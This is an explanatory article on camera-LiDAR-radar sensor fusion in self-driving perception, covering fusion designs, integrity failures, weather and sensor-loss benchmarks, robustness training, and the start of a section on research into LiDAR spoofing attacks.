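# Sensor fusion in AI perception: what it makes more robust and how one bad sensor can corrupt the result

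## How AI systems combine sensors and how an error gets through

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of a machine's surroundings or its own position. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. They carry cameras, a GPS receiver and motion sensors, usually radar, and often LiDAR, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Software, now mostly neural networks, turns this data into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds, and the car plans its path from that list. Researchers call each kind of sensor data, such as camera images or radar returns, a modality.

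Cars carry several sensors because they often fail under different conditions. Fog that blanks out a camera image barely affects radar. But fusion combines the inputs into one result, which may not show that one of them was wrong. In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe fusion as a new dependency that an attacker can turn from a safeguard into a point of failure. The software that plans and steers acts on the fused result as if it were correct.

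### What each sensor measures

A camera records color, texture and edges, which software needs to tell a pedestrian from a post or to read a traffic light. Each pixel gives the direction to an object but not its distance. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) points out that anything in a single image could be at any range along its line of sight. Software has to infer the range from cues such as apparent size, and the estimate is coarse. Darkness and glare make both recognition and range estimates worse.

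LiDAR measures distance directly and works at night. The cars that recorded the driving dataset *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) carried a LiDAR unit accurate to about 2 cm at up to 70 m. But its 32 beams are spread over 40 degrees vertically, so the point cloud is sparse, and only three or four beams strike an adult standing 21 m away. *PointPainting* (Vora, Lang and colleagues, 2019) shows a real scene in which a pedestrian and a pole, both 25 m from the car, look nearly the same in the point cloud. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates LiDAR as middling in rain and poor in fog, cameras as poor in both, and radar as good in both.

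Radar sends out radio waves and uses their reflections to measure an object's range, up to 200 to 300 m away, and its speed, through the Doppler effect. Its returns are even sparser than LiDAR's and its angular resolution is low, so it can readily detect something approaching at 12 m/s but is bad at identifying what it is or which lane it is in.

The car uses GPS and inertial sensors to estimate its own position. GPS gives an absolute position but drops out, especially among tall buildings. An inertial measurement unit tracks acceleration and rotation without any outside signal, so it can briefly fill in when GPS is lost. Software has to integrate acceleration twice to get position, which makes errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² puts the car half a meter off after ten seconds and 18 m off after a minute.

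### One pedestrian, three kinds of fusion

Suppose a pedestrian stands 21 m ahead of the car and 1 m to the right, beside a signpost. The car has a camera and a LiDAR. Wei and colleagues write the three standard designs as different orders of the same three operations. Let D₁ and D₂ be the raw data, E the network that extracts features, H the network that turns features into detections, and G the step that fuses:

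- early fusion: H(E(G(D₁, D₂)))
- feature-level fusion: H(G(E(D₁), E(D₂)))
- late fusion: G(H(E(D₁)), H(E(D₂)))

In early fusion, the software has to match LiDAR points to pixels before any detector runs. In PointPainting, a method by Vora and colleagues, an image network first scores every pixel for each class, such as pedestrian, car or background. The software then converts each LiDAR point's position from the LiDAR's coordinates to the car's, corrects for how far the car moved between the laser pulse and the camera exposure, and converts the result to the camera's coordinates. A camera matrix then maps this 3D position to a pixel.

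The last step uses perspective to project each point onto the image. A point X meters to the side and Z meters ahead lands f·X/Z pixels from the center of the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. For a nuScenes front camera, with 1,600 pixels across a 70-degree view, f is about 1,140, so the pedestrian's points land about 54 pixels right of center. The software looks up the class scores at that pixel and appends them to each point. The pedestrian's points, which held only a position and a reflectance, now also have a high score for "pedestrian", while the points on the signpost do not, so a LiDAR detector can separate the two. In the 2019 tests on nuScenes, this raised the average precision for pedestrians (a score from 0 to 1 for how completely and correctly a detector finds them) from 0.640 to 0.733.

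Combining the sensors relies on calibration, the stored position and angle of each sensor. If a stored angle is off by one degree, the points shift by 20 pixels, which is most of the pedestrian's width of about 27 pixels.

PointPainting can be classified in more than one way because the class scores it uses already come from a network. Wei and colleagues note that some place it between early and feature-level fusion. The 2023 model BEVFusion is a clear case of feature-level fusion. The camera and the LiDAR each have their own network, which writes features (lists of numbers with no fixed meaning) into a shared map of the ground seen from above. The cell 21 m ahead and 1 m to the right then holds both camera and LiDAR features, and further layers mix them and output one box labeled "pedestrian". Wei and colleagues call feature-level fusion the most widely used approach, and *Adversarial Robustness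 of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that it is also the preferred approach in recent models that pair cameras with radar.

Once the network has combined the sensors' features, it is difficult to tell how much each sensor contributed to a detection, which makes failures harder to diagnose, according to *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025). *Fusion Is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes how a disturbance in the image passes through the network's camera layers into the fused features and then into the output, even though the LiDAR data are sound.

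Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately, then combines the resulting detections. The LiDAR detector outputs a 3D box around the pedestrian, and the image detector outputs a 2D one. Khan and colleagues describe the usual way to match them, which is to project the 3D box into the image, divide the area where the two boxes overlap by the total area they cover, and accept the match if the ratio exceeds a threshold. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a review, says that late fusion tolerates partial sensor failure but misses finer links between the raw signals.

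That tolerance depends on how the designer handles a box that comes from only one sensor. If the car requires both sensors to agree, it ignores a pedestrian the camera fails to detect. If it accepts a detection from either sensor, it also accepts every false detection from either one. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detecting Multi-sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* that a fusion method can hardly determine which sensor to rely on at a given moment. Late fusion can at least compare two separate detections. In the other two designs, the network receives data that is already combined, and no step has to check whether the sensors agree.

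### Complementarity and redundancy

There are two different reasons for combining sensors, and people often run them together. Castanedo (2013), in *A Review of Data Fusion Techniques*, takes the distinction from the roboticist Hugh Durrant-Whyte. Sources are complementary when they supply different parts of the picture, as two cameras do that point in different directions. They are redundant when they supply information about the same target, so that agreement between them raises confidence. (A further class, cooperative sources, yields something that neither has alone, as when two views of one object give its depth.)

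Complementary sensors, which measure different things, make a system more capable but no safer against a wrong reading. One sensor can check another only if they measure at least partly the same thing. Only the camera can detect whether a traffic light is red, for example, so if the camera gets the color wrong, lidar data can't reveal the error.

Caesar and colleagues cite the view that a car's sensors provide redundancy "in the face of sabotage, failure, adverse conditions and blind spots". They do so only to the extent that their measurements overlap, which is less than the number of sensors suggests. Camera and LiDAR overlap well on direction, since both can show that an object is slightly to the right. They overlap poorly on range, which LiDAR measures to within centimeters but a camera can only estimate from appearance. If an error moves a LiDAR point farther away along the camera's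 line of sight, the point still projects onto the same pixel, so the projection test doesn't detect the error.

Combining sensors did not automatically make detectors more accurate. In 2019, Vora and colleagues observed that the leading detectors on the main benchmarks used LiDAR alone and beat those that added images, even though extra information should never hurt. By 2023, Cheng and colleagues could report that fusion models outperformed single-sensor detectors. There is now good evidence that fusion improves accuracy when the sensors work properly, mostly because they provide complementary information.

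### Weighting by stated precision

Where two sensors do measure the same quantity, the textbook method is to weight each reading by the inverse of its variance, that is, of its squared standard deviation. For readings x₁ and x₂ with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the fused value and its variance are

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Weighting each sensor's reading by the inverse of its variance gives the weighted average with the smallest variance, provided that the errors are independent and the stated variances are correct. The Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a vehicle's position, repeats this kind of weighting at every time step, with a prediction as one of the inputs.

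If the camera puts the pedestrian at 20 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the LiDAR at 21 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the weights are 1/4 = 0.25 and 1/0.04 = 25. The fused distance is (0.25 × 20 + 25 × 21) / 25.25 = 20.99 m. Its standard deviation is √(1/25.25) = 0.199 m, only slightly lower than the LiDAR's. The LiDAR gets 99% of the weight, which is correct if its stated precision is accurate.

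If the LiDAR wrongly reads 30 m with the same stated precision, the fused distance becomes (0.25 × 20 + 25 × 30) / 25.25 = 29.9 m. The camera's nearly correct reading lowers the result by only 10 cm. The stated standard deviation is still 0.199 m, because the second formula doesn't use the readings. The fused value is now wrong by about 45 of its own standard deviations. The error is about 9 m, which a car at 50 km/h covers in under two thirds of a second.

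Abu Bakr and Lee (2017), in *Distributed Multisensor Data Fusion under Unknown Correlation and Data Inconsistency*, trace the problem to the assumption that a sensor's stated variance accounts for everything that can disturb the sensor. The variance accounts for noise but not glitches, slow failures or dead components, and fusing data corrupted by these faults with good data can give severely inaccurate results.

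The car could have detected the fault by comparing the two readings. If both sensors were as precise as stated, the gap between their readings would have a standard deviation of about 2 m, and a 10 m gap would occur less than once in a million times. A simple check would catch a gap that large, but it would not show which sensor was wrong, and settling that by vote takes at least a third sensor. A coarse sensor can expose only large errors in a precise one, however. For example, if the LiDAR reads 23 m, the gap is 3 m, which two healthy sensors would exceed about one time in seven. No sensible alarm would go off, so the car would place the pedestrian at 22.97 m, still give or take 0.2 m.

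Another remedy is to increase the stated uncertainty when inputs disagree. Covariance union, one of the methods that Abu Bakr and Lee review, produces an estimate uncertain enough to be consistent with every input, on the assumption that at least one of them is sound. For the readings of 20 m and 30 m, it gives 24.8 m with a standard deviation of 5.2 m. That estimate is not much use for steering, but it reflects the disagreement between the readings, and a planner could respond by slowing down. Abu Bakr and Lee consider the method slow and its results too cautious.

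The sensors' errors may also not be independent. If two identical cameras each have a standard deviation of 2 m, fusion that assumes independence gives a combined standard deviation of 1.4 m. But if low sun causes the same error in both, the true standard deviation is still 2 m. An event or condition that makes several sensors fail together is called a common cause. It also makes comparing the sensors unreliable as a check, because their readings may be wrong in the same way.

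### Integrity failures

The 30 m example shows a failure of what navigation engineers call integrity. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), an entry in the European Space Agency's reference work on satellite navigation, defines integrity as the measure of trust that can be placed in the correctness of the information a system supplies, including the system's ability to warn people promptly when they should not use that information. In sensor fusion, an integrity failure occurs when the output is wrong but the system still treats it as trustworthy.

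This is different from low accuracy, where the errors are large but the system reports them as large. It is also different from losing a sensor, which mainly threatens continuity, defined in RNT Foundation's positioning and timing glossary, *PNT Terms Definitions*, as the ability to keep working without interruption. Throughout the table, the pedestrian is at 21 m and the camera reads 20 m with a standard deviation of 2 m.

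| Situation | LiDAR reading and stated deviation | Fused distance | Stated deviation of the result | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors sound | 21 m, 0.2 m | 20.99 m | 0.2 m | 0.01 m |
| Low accuracy | 24 m, 2 m | 22 m | 1.4 m | 1 m |
| LiDAR lost | none | 20 m | 2 m | 1 m |
| Integrity failure | 30 m, 0.2 m | 29.9 m | 0.2 m | 8.9 m |

A car that has lost its LiDAR, and registers the loss, can slow down. In the last row it has no reason to.

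Neural networks that fuse features learn their own weighting from training data instead of applying the inverse-variance formula, and they output a confidence score instead of a standard deviation. The two columns on the right can still differ in the same way when a detector gives a high score to a box in the wrong place or misses a person standing in the road.

A corrupted sensor produces wrong or degraded data because of a fault, weather or wear. A compromised sensor produces data that an attacker controls or influences, for instance by spoofing, which means sending the sensor false signals that it registers as real. The arithmetic is the same in both cases. Security specialists also use "integrity" in a narrower sense, to mean that nobody has altered the data without permission. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists this sense beside the navigational one. A spoofed LiDAR's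 false data can have integrity in this sense, because they reach the computer exactly as the sensor recorded them.

### Datasets, scores and attackers

Most fusion experiments use recorded drives. The 2012 KITTI dataset, from Karlsruhe, pairs LiDAR scans with images from forward-facing cameras. It has about 7,500 labeled samples for training and as many for testing, none recorded at night or in rain. The larger nuScenes dataset, from Boston and Singapore, has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded with six cameras, five radars and a LiDAR. About 19% of its labeled frames were recorded in rain and about 12% at night.

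The usual score for object detectors is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Average precision summarizes how high precision stays as the detector lowers its confidence threshold to find more objects, and mAP is the mean of this over object classes. KITTI counts a match when the detector's box overlaps the object's true box by enough. nuScenes instead uses the distance between the boxes' centers on the ground, and averages the score over distance limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m.

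On that scale, the pedestrian whom the faulty LiDAR moved to 29.9 m counts as missed at all four tolerances, and the one at 22.97 m counts as found at two. The score does not record whether the system gave any warning. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) notes that nuScenes also excludes from the evaluation any object with no LiDAR or radar returns. This matters for questions of redundancy because a detector earns nothing for finding a pedestrian whom only the camera picked up.

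Studies of deliberate attacks distinguish between white-box attacks, which the attacker designs using knowledge of the model's internals or those of a close stand-in, and black-box attacks, which the attacker designs without that knowledge. White-box attacks come closer to testing the worst case, but black-box attacks are easier for an outsider to attempt because they require less knowledge. Keeping the model secret does not prevent black-box attacks.

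## Detectors tested with failed sensors and bad weather

On clean data, the better fused detectors beat single-sensor detectors by a wide margin. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested six detectors on nuScenes. The LiDAR-only CenterPoint had an mAP of 0.568, and the camera-only DETR3D had 0.349. Two feature-level fusion models, TransFusion and BEVFusion, reached 0.669 and 0.679. Scores have risen since then. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.749 for a fused detector on the nuScenes validation scenes.

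Adding cameras did not always help. PointAugmenting, which attaches image features to LiDAR points much as PointPainting attaches class scores, scored 0.469 in the same tests, well below CenterPoint. On a second dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, the gain from adding cameras nearly vanished, with TransFusion scoring 0.667 and CenterPoint 0.660. Yu and colleagues suggest that either the fusion methods use the images poorly or the images add less than people assume.

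### Darkness, rain, fog and snow

Most tests of bad conditions are simulations. Researchers take existing recordings, damage the images and point clouds by computer, and score the same detector on both versions. This isolates the effect of the damage. That is hard to do with real drives because a snowy dataset usually also comes from a different city and car.

Darkened images cannot affect a LiDAR-only detector, so the question at night is whether they drag a fused detector below that level. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, simulated low light on nuScenes at three levels. At the heaviest level BEVFusion fell from 0.685 to 0.620, still above the 0.568 that Yu and colleagues measured for CenterPoint. FUTR3D, another fused detector, fell from 0.674 to 0.544, slightly below it. (Two groups published detectors called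 BEVFusion. Yu and colleagues tested one and the other studies in this section mostly use the other, but their clean scores are within 0.01.)

In *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, Dong, Kang and colleagues (2023) built nuScenes-C, the main benchmark for weather, along with versions for KITTI and Waymo. They defined 27 corruptions in five groups (weather, sensor faults, motion, unusual objects and misalignment), each at five severities, and tested 24 detectors. They simulated rain, snow and fog with physical models of the effect on laser pulses and with image filters for the cameras. Fused detectors resisted the corruptions better than single-sensor ones, and camera-only detectors were extremely vulnerable to damaged images.

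*Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) lists BEVFusion's scores on nuScenes-C, averaged over the five severity levels. Its mAP fell from 0.685 on clean data to 0.661 in rain, 0.644 in strong sunlight, 0.628 in snow and 0.541 in fog. These losses are small except in fog.

Results are much worse on the KITTI version. Focals Conv-F, a fused detector, had an average precision for cars of 0.859 on clean data, 0.451 in fog, 0.420 in rain and 0.346 in snow. Training data probably explain part of the difference, since KITTI, unlike nuScenes, has no labeled samples from rain. KITTI's overlap rule for matching boxes is also stricter than the distance limits that nuScenes uses. The benefit of fusion in bad weather therefore varies greatly between models and datasets.

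Simulated weather may also differ from real weather, but Dong and colleagues found that detectors' scores on simulated weather were consistent with their scores on real data. Researchers still rely on these tests. For example, *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) evaluates its detector on both KITTI-C and nuScenes-C.

BEVFusion averaged 0.614 over 21 of the nuScenes-C corruptions, a loss of 10%. Its score fell much further in two of the tests, to 0.272 when the simulation blocked part of the LiDAR's field of view and to 0.276 when noise entered motion compensation, the step that corrects each LiDAR point for the car's own movement during the scan. In the other 19 tests, it never fell below 0.54. Corrupting the images alone never lowered the score by more than about 0.04.

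Dong and colleagues also noticed that the better a fused detector tolerated damaged images, the worse it tended to tolerate damaged point clouds.

### MultiCorrupt

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at how a detector's design affects this trade-off. It tested five leading detectors, all of which fuse features, on nuScenes data with ten corruptions, each at three severities. Three of the corruptions affect the cameras (darkness, overexposure and missing frames), two affect the LiDAR (fewer points and fewer beams), and five affect both (fog, snow, motion blur, spatial misalignment and temporal misalignment).

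They measured performance with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines mAP with the errors in a box's position, size, orientation and speed. For each corruption, they divided the NDS on corrupted data by the NDS on clean data and averaged the result over the three severities. A value of 1 means the corruption had no effect.

| Detector | Missing camera frames | Darkness | Fewer LiDAR beams | Fog | Mean of all ten |
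|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.786 | 0.806 | 0.865 |
| SparseFusion | 0.954 | 0.963 | 0.689 | 0.767 | 0.834 |
| BEVFusion | 0.974 | 0.969 | 0.676 | 0.752 | 0.830 |
| TransFusion | 0.985 | 0.988 | 0.633 | 0.754 | 0.824 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.842 | 0.929 | 0.655 | 0.583 | 0.795 |

TransFusion was the least affected by camera damage and the most affected by the loss of LiDAR beams. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to its design, which proposes object locations from the LiDAR data alone and uses the images only to refine the result. A detector that hardly uses its cameras loses little accuracy when they fail, so a high score on the camera tests can reflect dependence on the LiDAR.

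DeepInteraction came last. It mixes the two sensors' features early and gives them equal importance, so noise in either one spreads to the other. CMT, which came first, also treats the sensors equally, but it keeps their features separate for longer, and its training included scenes with one sensor removed at random. The benchmark results don't show which of these two differences mattered more, and Beemelmanns and colleagues say that the training method needs further study.

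The benchmark's results are hard to compare across sensors because there is no common scale of severity. The LiDAR tests left 16, 8 or 4 of 32 beams, while the missing-camera test dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of frames. Ratios based on NDS also make detectors look more robust than a count of objects found would, because NDS gives credit for accurate boxes around the objects a detector still finds. When Yu and colleagues narrowed the LiDAR's view to 120 degrees, for example, TransFusion kept 65% of its NDS but only 30% of its mAP.

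*Unity is Strength* (2024) tests whether fusion still helps when someone physically interferes with a sensor. Its benchmark simulates five types of attack on LiDAR and six on cameras, and covers seven fused and five single-sensor detectors. MultiCorrupt has no single-sensor detectors, so it can rank fused designs but cannot show whether fusion itself helped. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* compared fused and single-sensor detectors that draw 2D boxes. The fused models were usually both more accurate and more robust when an attack affected only one sensor.

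### A sensor missing altogether

A fused detector can do much worse than a detector built only for the sensor that still works. In the 120-degree test, Yu and colleagues left all six cameras intact. TransFusion's mAP fell to 0.203 and BEVFusion's to 0.211, even though both had some LiDAR data as well as the camera images. DETR3D, which uses only the camera images, scored 0.349.

With the LiDAR limited to a 120-degree view, a third of the circle around the car, TransFusion kept just under a third of its clean score. This suggests that it found objects within the LiDAR's remaining view and almost none elsewhere, even though the cameras covered the rest.

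Removing the LiDAR completely shows the dependence on it more clearly. In the table, the scores for DETR3D come from Yu and colleagues, those for BEVFusion come from *SB-BEVFusion* by Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026), and most of the others come from Thai and colleagues.

| Detector | Built or trained for missing sensors | mAP with both sensors | mAP without LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | uses cameras only | – | 0.349 |
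| TransFusion | no | 0.669 | 0.000 |
| SparseFusion | no | 0.710 | 0.000 |
| BEVFusion | no | 0.669 | 0.011 |
| UniBEV | yes | 0.642 | 0.350 |
| CMT | yes | 0.703 | 0.383 |
| MetaBEV | yes | 0.680 | 0.390 |
| MoME | yes | 0.712 | 0.424 |

SparseFusion's score of zero is surprising because it came second in MultiCorrupt. Beemelmanns and colleagues had credited its separate detection branches for each sensor, which should limit how far damage to one sensor can spread. But MultiCorrupt always left at least four LiDAR beams, so it never tested total LiDAR loss, and a good average over partial damage is evidently a poor predictor of how a detector handles that.

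Losing the cameras is usually less serious. Without images, BEVFusion scored 0.564 in the tests by Essl and colleagues, about the same as the LiDAR-only CenterPoint. One exception is MVX-Net, which attaches image features to the LiDAR data early on. Its score fell from 0.610 to 0.327 when Yu and colleagues removed camera inputs, far below CenterPoint's 0.568, because its use of LiDAR data depended on the images.

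A car can notice when a sensor sends nothing, and could switch to a detector that doesn't need that sensor. But Thai and colleagues point out that when a sensor is damaged, the network that processes its data still produces features of the expected shape, and the fusion step uses them as usual.

### Why clean training leaves the balance open

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, explain over-reliance on one sensor with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that the quantity to predict, y, depends on three pieces of information:

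y = β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃

Only the first sensor measures z₁, only the second measures z₂, and both measure z₃. For a camera and a LiDAR, z₁ might be color, z₂ depth, and z₃ whatever indicates that an object is there at all. The fused model receives z₃ twice, once from each sensor, and gives the two copies weights g₁ and g₂:

f = (β₁z₁ + g₁z₃) + (β₂z₂ + g₂z₃)

On clean data the two copies are identical, so the prediction is perfect whenever g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Clean data can therefore determine the sum of the weights but not how to divide it between them.

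How the shared weight is divided matters when a sensor goes wrong. Suppose the private weights β₁ and β₂ are both 1, and the shared weight β₃ is 10, split into g₁ = 1 and g₂ = 9. Suppose also that an error of 0.5 is added to everything one sensor reports.

- If the first sensor is wrong, the output is off by 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.
- If the second sensor is wrong, the output is off by 1 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.
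- If the split had been even, 5 and 5, either sensor would put the output off by 1 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.

All of these models perform equally well on a clean benchmark. Someone who tested the uneven model only with a faulty first sensor would wrongly conclude that it was robust. It would be a similar mistake to call TransFusion robust based only on its scores in dark conditions.

An even split lowers the worst-case error from 5 to 3, but the two errors still add up to 6 (3 + 3 instead of 1 + 5), so it only shifts error from one sensor to the other. To do better, the model has to recognize when a sensor goes bad and change its weights.

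Kim and Ghosh show that clean data give no reason to avoid a lopsided detector, but their model doesn't prove that training will produce one. They note that ordinary least squares, solved in the standard way, picks the even split. The evidence that deep networks often end up relying heavily on LiDAR is empirical, and comes from how the performance of TransFusion, SparseFusion and BEVFusion collapses without it.

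### Training against the worst single fault

Kim and Ghosh's remedy is to make the balance part of the training objective. For each sensor in turn, they add noise ε to that sensor only, compute the loss, and keep the largest:

L = maxᵢ L(y, f(x₁, …, xᵢ + εᵢ, …, xₙ))

In the linear model, if damage adds independent noise of variance σ² to every component of one sensor, the expected squared error is σ²(β₁² + g₁²) when the first sensor is damaged and σ²(β₂² + g₂²) when the second is. For the weights above, the even split makes the larger of these two errors as small as possible, at 26σ², compared with 82σ² for the split of 1 to 9.

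An even split is not always best. If the second sensor's private weight is 6 instead of 1, the best split gives 6.75 of the shared weight to the first sensor and 3.25 to the second. The error is then about 46.6σ² whichever sensor fails, compared with up to 61σ² for an even split. The second sensor already provides more information that no other sensor can, so the model should rely on it less for what both can measure. Adding noise to all sensors at once is simpler, but it falls short here because in the linear model it always leads to the even split.

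For a real network, the training alternates between clean and noisy batches. On a noisy batch, the algorithm runs the network once for each sensor, with that sensor's data corrupted, and updates the network on whichever version did worst. Kim and Ghosh tested this on the KITTI dataset with AVOD, a detector that averages camera and LiDAR features. They added random noise to the pixel values or LiDAR coordinates. The scores are average precision for detecting cars at KITTI's moderate difficulty level.

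| Training | Clean data | Worse of the two single-sensor faults | Gap between the two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 0.727 | 0.418 | 0.224 |
| Noise in both sensors at once | 0.667 | 0.527 | 0.127 |
| Worst single fault | 0.671 | 0.621 | 0.034 |

The worst-fault score rose by 0.20 and the detector became almost equally tolerant of either fault, but its score on clean data fell by 0.056. Kim and Ghosh describe the clean performance as preserved, which is accurate for the easiest cars (0.764 before, 0.763 after) but an overstatement for those of moderate difficulty.

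They also replaced the plain average with a layer that learns which parts of each sensor's features to mix. Even without noise in training, this raised the worst-fault score from 0.418 to 0.540, with a similar drop in the score on clean data. The detector trained with noise was tested on the same kind of noise, so its results are weak evidence of how it would handle mud on a lens or a fault that nobody thought to simulate. Later work has the same limitation.

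Protecting only the sensor that seems weaker can backfire. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models* found that training a fused detector on attacks against one sensor often reduced its robustness to attacks on the other. In the linear model, this happens when shared weight moves from the protected sensor to the other one.

### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

The most direct way to help a detector cope with a failed sensor is to remove sensors during training. Essl and colleagues modified BEVFusion so that one network could process LiDAR features, camera features or the average of both, then trained it on every scene in all three forms. This raised mAP from 0.011 to 0.200 without LiDAR and from 0.564 to 0.645 without cameras. With both sensors working, performance barely changed, as mAP rose from 0.669 to 0.674 and NDS fell from 0.703 to 0.697.

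That is much better than detecting almost nothing, but 0.200 is still well below DETR3D's 0.349. UniBEV, which processes the images differently before fusion, reaches 0.350 without LiDAR but has a lower clean score, 0.642. CMT and MoME have higher scores than UniBEV both on clean data and without LiDAR, so a detector can tolerate a missing sensor and still have a high clean score.

The modified BEVFusion improved much less when sensors were damaged instead of missing. Across five MultiCorrupt corruptions, it kept an average of 76.8% of its clean NDS, up from 74.9% before the modification. This is probably because the network skips the fusion step only when a sensor is absent. If a fogged LiDAR still sends points, the software averages its features with the camera's as before.

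MambaFusion estimates each sensor's reliability and also removes sensors at random during training. For every cell of its map of the ground, each sensor's network predicts its own variance. The fusion step then uses inverse-variance weighting, the textbook rule, together with a learned measure of reliability based on cues such as the density of LiDAR points. It has the same weakness as the textbook rule, because a damaged sensor loses influence only if its predicted variance rises with the damage.

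Another approach uses separate branches, often called experts, for the camera, the LiDAR and the two combined, with a small network that sets the weight given to each. Ding and colleagues added such branches to BEVFusion and trained the network to separate information that both sensors carry from information that only one has, much like z₃ and z₁ in Kim and Ghosh's model. They trained only on clean data, so the damage in the tests was new to the detector. Its mAP on clean data rose from 0.685 to 0.695. It scored 0.228 with a single LiDAR beam left, compared with BEVFusion's 0.113, and 0.296 with a 120-degree LiDAR view, compared with 0.220. Both of its scores with damaged LiDAR are still lower than DETR3D's, which uses only cameras.

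MoME, from 2025, also uses experts and picks among them for each candidate object. It had the best score in the table for missing LiDAR, 0.424, but it does badly when LiDAR is present and a few of the points are wrong. Thai and colleagues reran it on nuScenes-C and found that LiDAR crosstalk cut its mAP from 0.712 to 0.108. Crosstalk occurs when several LiDARs operate close together, and the benchmark simulates it by adding strong noise to a small subset of the points. BEVFusion, which detects almost nothing without LiDAR, kept an mAP of 0.673 in the same kind of test. The MoME figure is for the second of five severities and the BEVFusion figure is an average over all five, so the comparison, if anything, understates the gap. Thai and colleagues don't explain the failure, but MoME's routing step may still treat the LiDAR data as reliable.

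Thai and colleagues' method leaves an existing detector unchanged and inserts small networks before the fusion step, trained on simulated damage to correct the camera and LiDAR features. This takes fewer resources than retraining the detector and requires no signal at run time that a sensor is faulty. On KITTI-C, it raised Focals Conv-F's average under corruption from 0.737 to 0.770, with no loss on clean data. The gains were largest in bad weather: from 0.346 to 0.547 in snow, from 0.420 to 0.622 in rain and from 0.451 to 0.603 in fog.

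The method did less for MoME, a stronger detector, on nuScenes. Its average score under corruption rose from 0.622 to 0.632, while its clean score fell from 0.712 to 0.707. Scores improved on only 11 of the 21 corruptions, and MoME still failed almost completely under crosstalk, scoring 0.163. With the LiDAR gone, the score went from 0.424 to 0.421, as expected, because the method can only correct features that are still there.

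RoboFusion, a 2024 detector that uses image features from a large general-purpose vision model, scores higher on KITTI-C, with 0.853 in snow and 0.855 in fog. Its largest version runs at about 3 frames per second, compared with 21 for the repaired Focals Conv-F, but the two measurements followed different protocols. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) also restores degraded data, and tests its method on both simulated data and the DENSE dataset, which has real fog with visibility between 20 and 100 m.

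### Damage to both sensors at once

Most of these tests damage one sensor and leave the other intact, which is the case fusion is best suited to, but real snow affects both. Ding and colleagues tested the same three corruptions on the LiDAR alone, on the cameras alone and on both together, each at the heaviest level. The table shows how far BEVFusion's mAP fell from its clean score of 0.685.

| Corruption | LiDAR only | Cameras only | Sum of the two | Both together |
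|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.052 | 0.026 | 0.078 | 0.096 |
| Snow | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.092 | 0.121 |
| Motion blur | 0.109 | 0.043 | 0.152 | 0.177 |

In all three cases, the loss when both sensors are damaged is greater than the sum of the losses when each is damaged alone. An undamaged sensor makes up for part of the other's loss, but it can't do this when a common cause damages both. Adding up the losses from separate sensor tests would therefore underestimate the risk, at least for this detector.

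The version with expert branches lost less. Its mAP fell by 0.056 in fog, 0.111 in snow and 0.167 in motion blur, but each drop was still larger than the sum of its separate losses. In joint snow it scored 0.584 against BEVFusion's 0.564, a much smaller advantage than it had with one LiDAR beam.

The measured effect of fog on both sensors varies between simulations. BEVFusion kept a nuScenes detection score (NDS) of 0.652 in the heaviest fog that Ding and colleagues used. Essl and colleagues tested it in MultiCorrupt's heaviest fog, with visibility of about 50 m, and measured 0.345, less than half its score on clean data. Their own detector, which they had trained with sensors missing, scored 0.357.

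## False LiDAR points against camera-LiDAR detectors

An attacker can choose errors that the other sensor's data won't contradict, whereas weather and faults damage a sensor's data at random. LiDAR is vulnerable because it registers outside laser light as echoes of its own pulses, so a second laser can add points where there is no object. In the early attack study *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), the attacker could choose where the fake points appeared because the LiDAR being tested fired its pulses in a fixed sequence.

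Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether adding a camera protects against such spoofing. They studied eight perception systems, three using LiDAR alone and five combining it with a camera. They ran more than 75 million simulated attacks on seven of the systems, using KITTI recordings, and tested the eighth, Baidu's Apollo driving software, separately in a driving simulator. The simulated attacker could not tamper with the camera and knew nothing about the perception model (a black-box attack).

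### False points that ignore the camera

The first attack placed up to 200 false points 5 to 8 m ahead of the vehicle, in the pattern of a partly hidden car, regardless of what the camera showed there. With 60 or more points, it had a consistently high success rate against all three LiDAR-only detectors. Against three of the four fused detectors in this test, it generally worked in fewer than 5% of attempts, and against some in fewer than 1%. These detectors had no special defense against spoofing.

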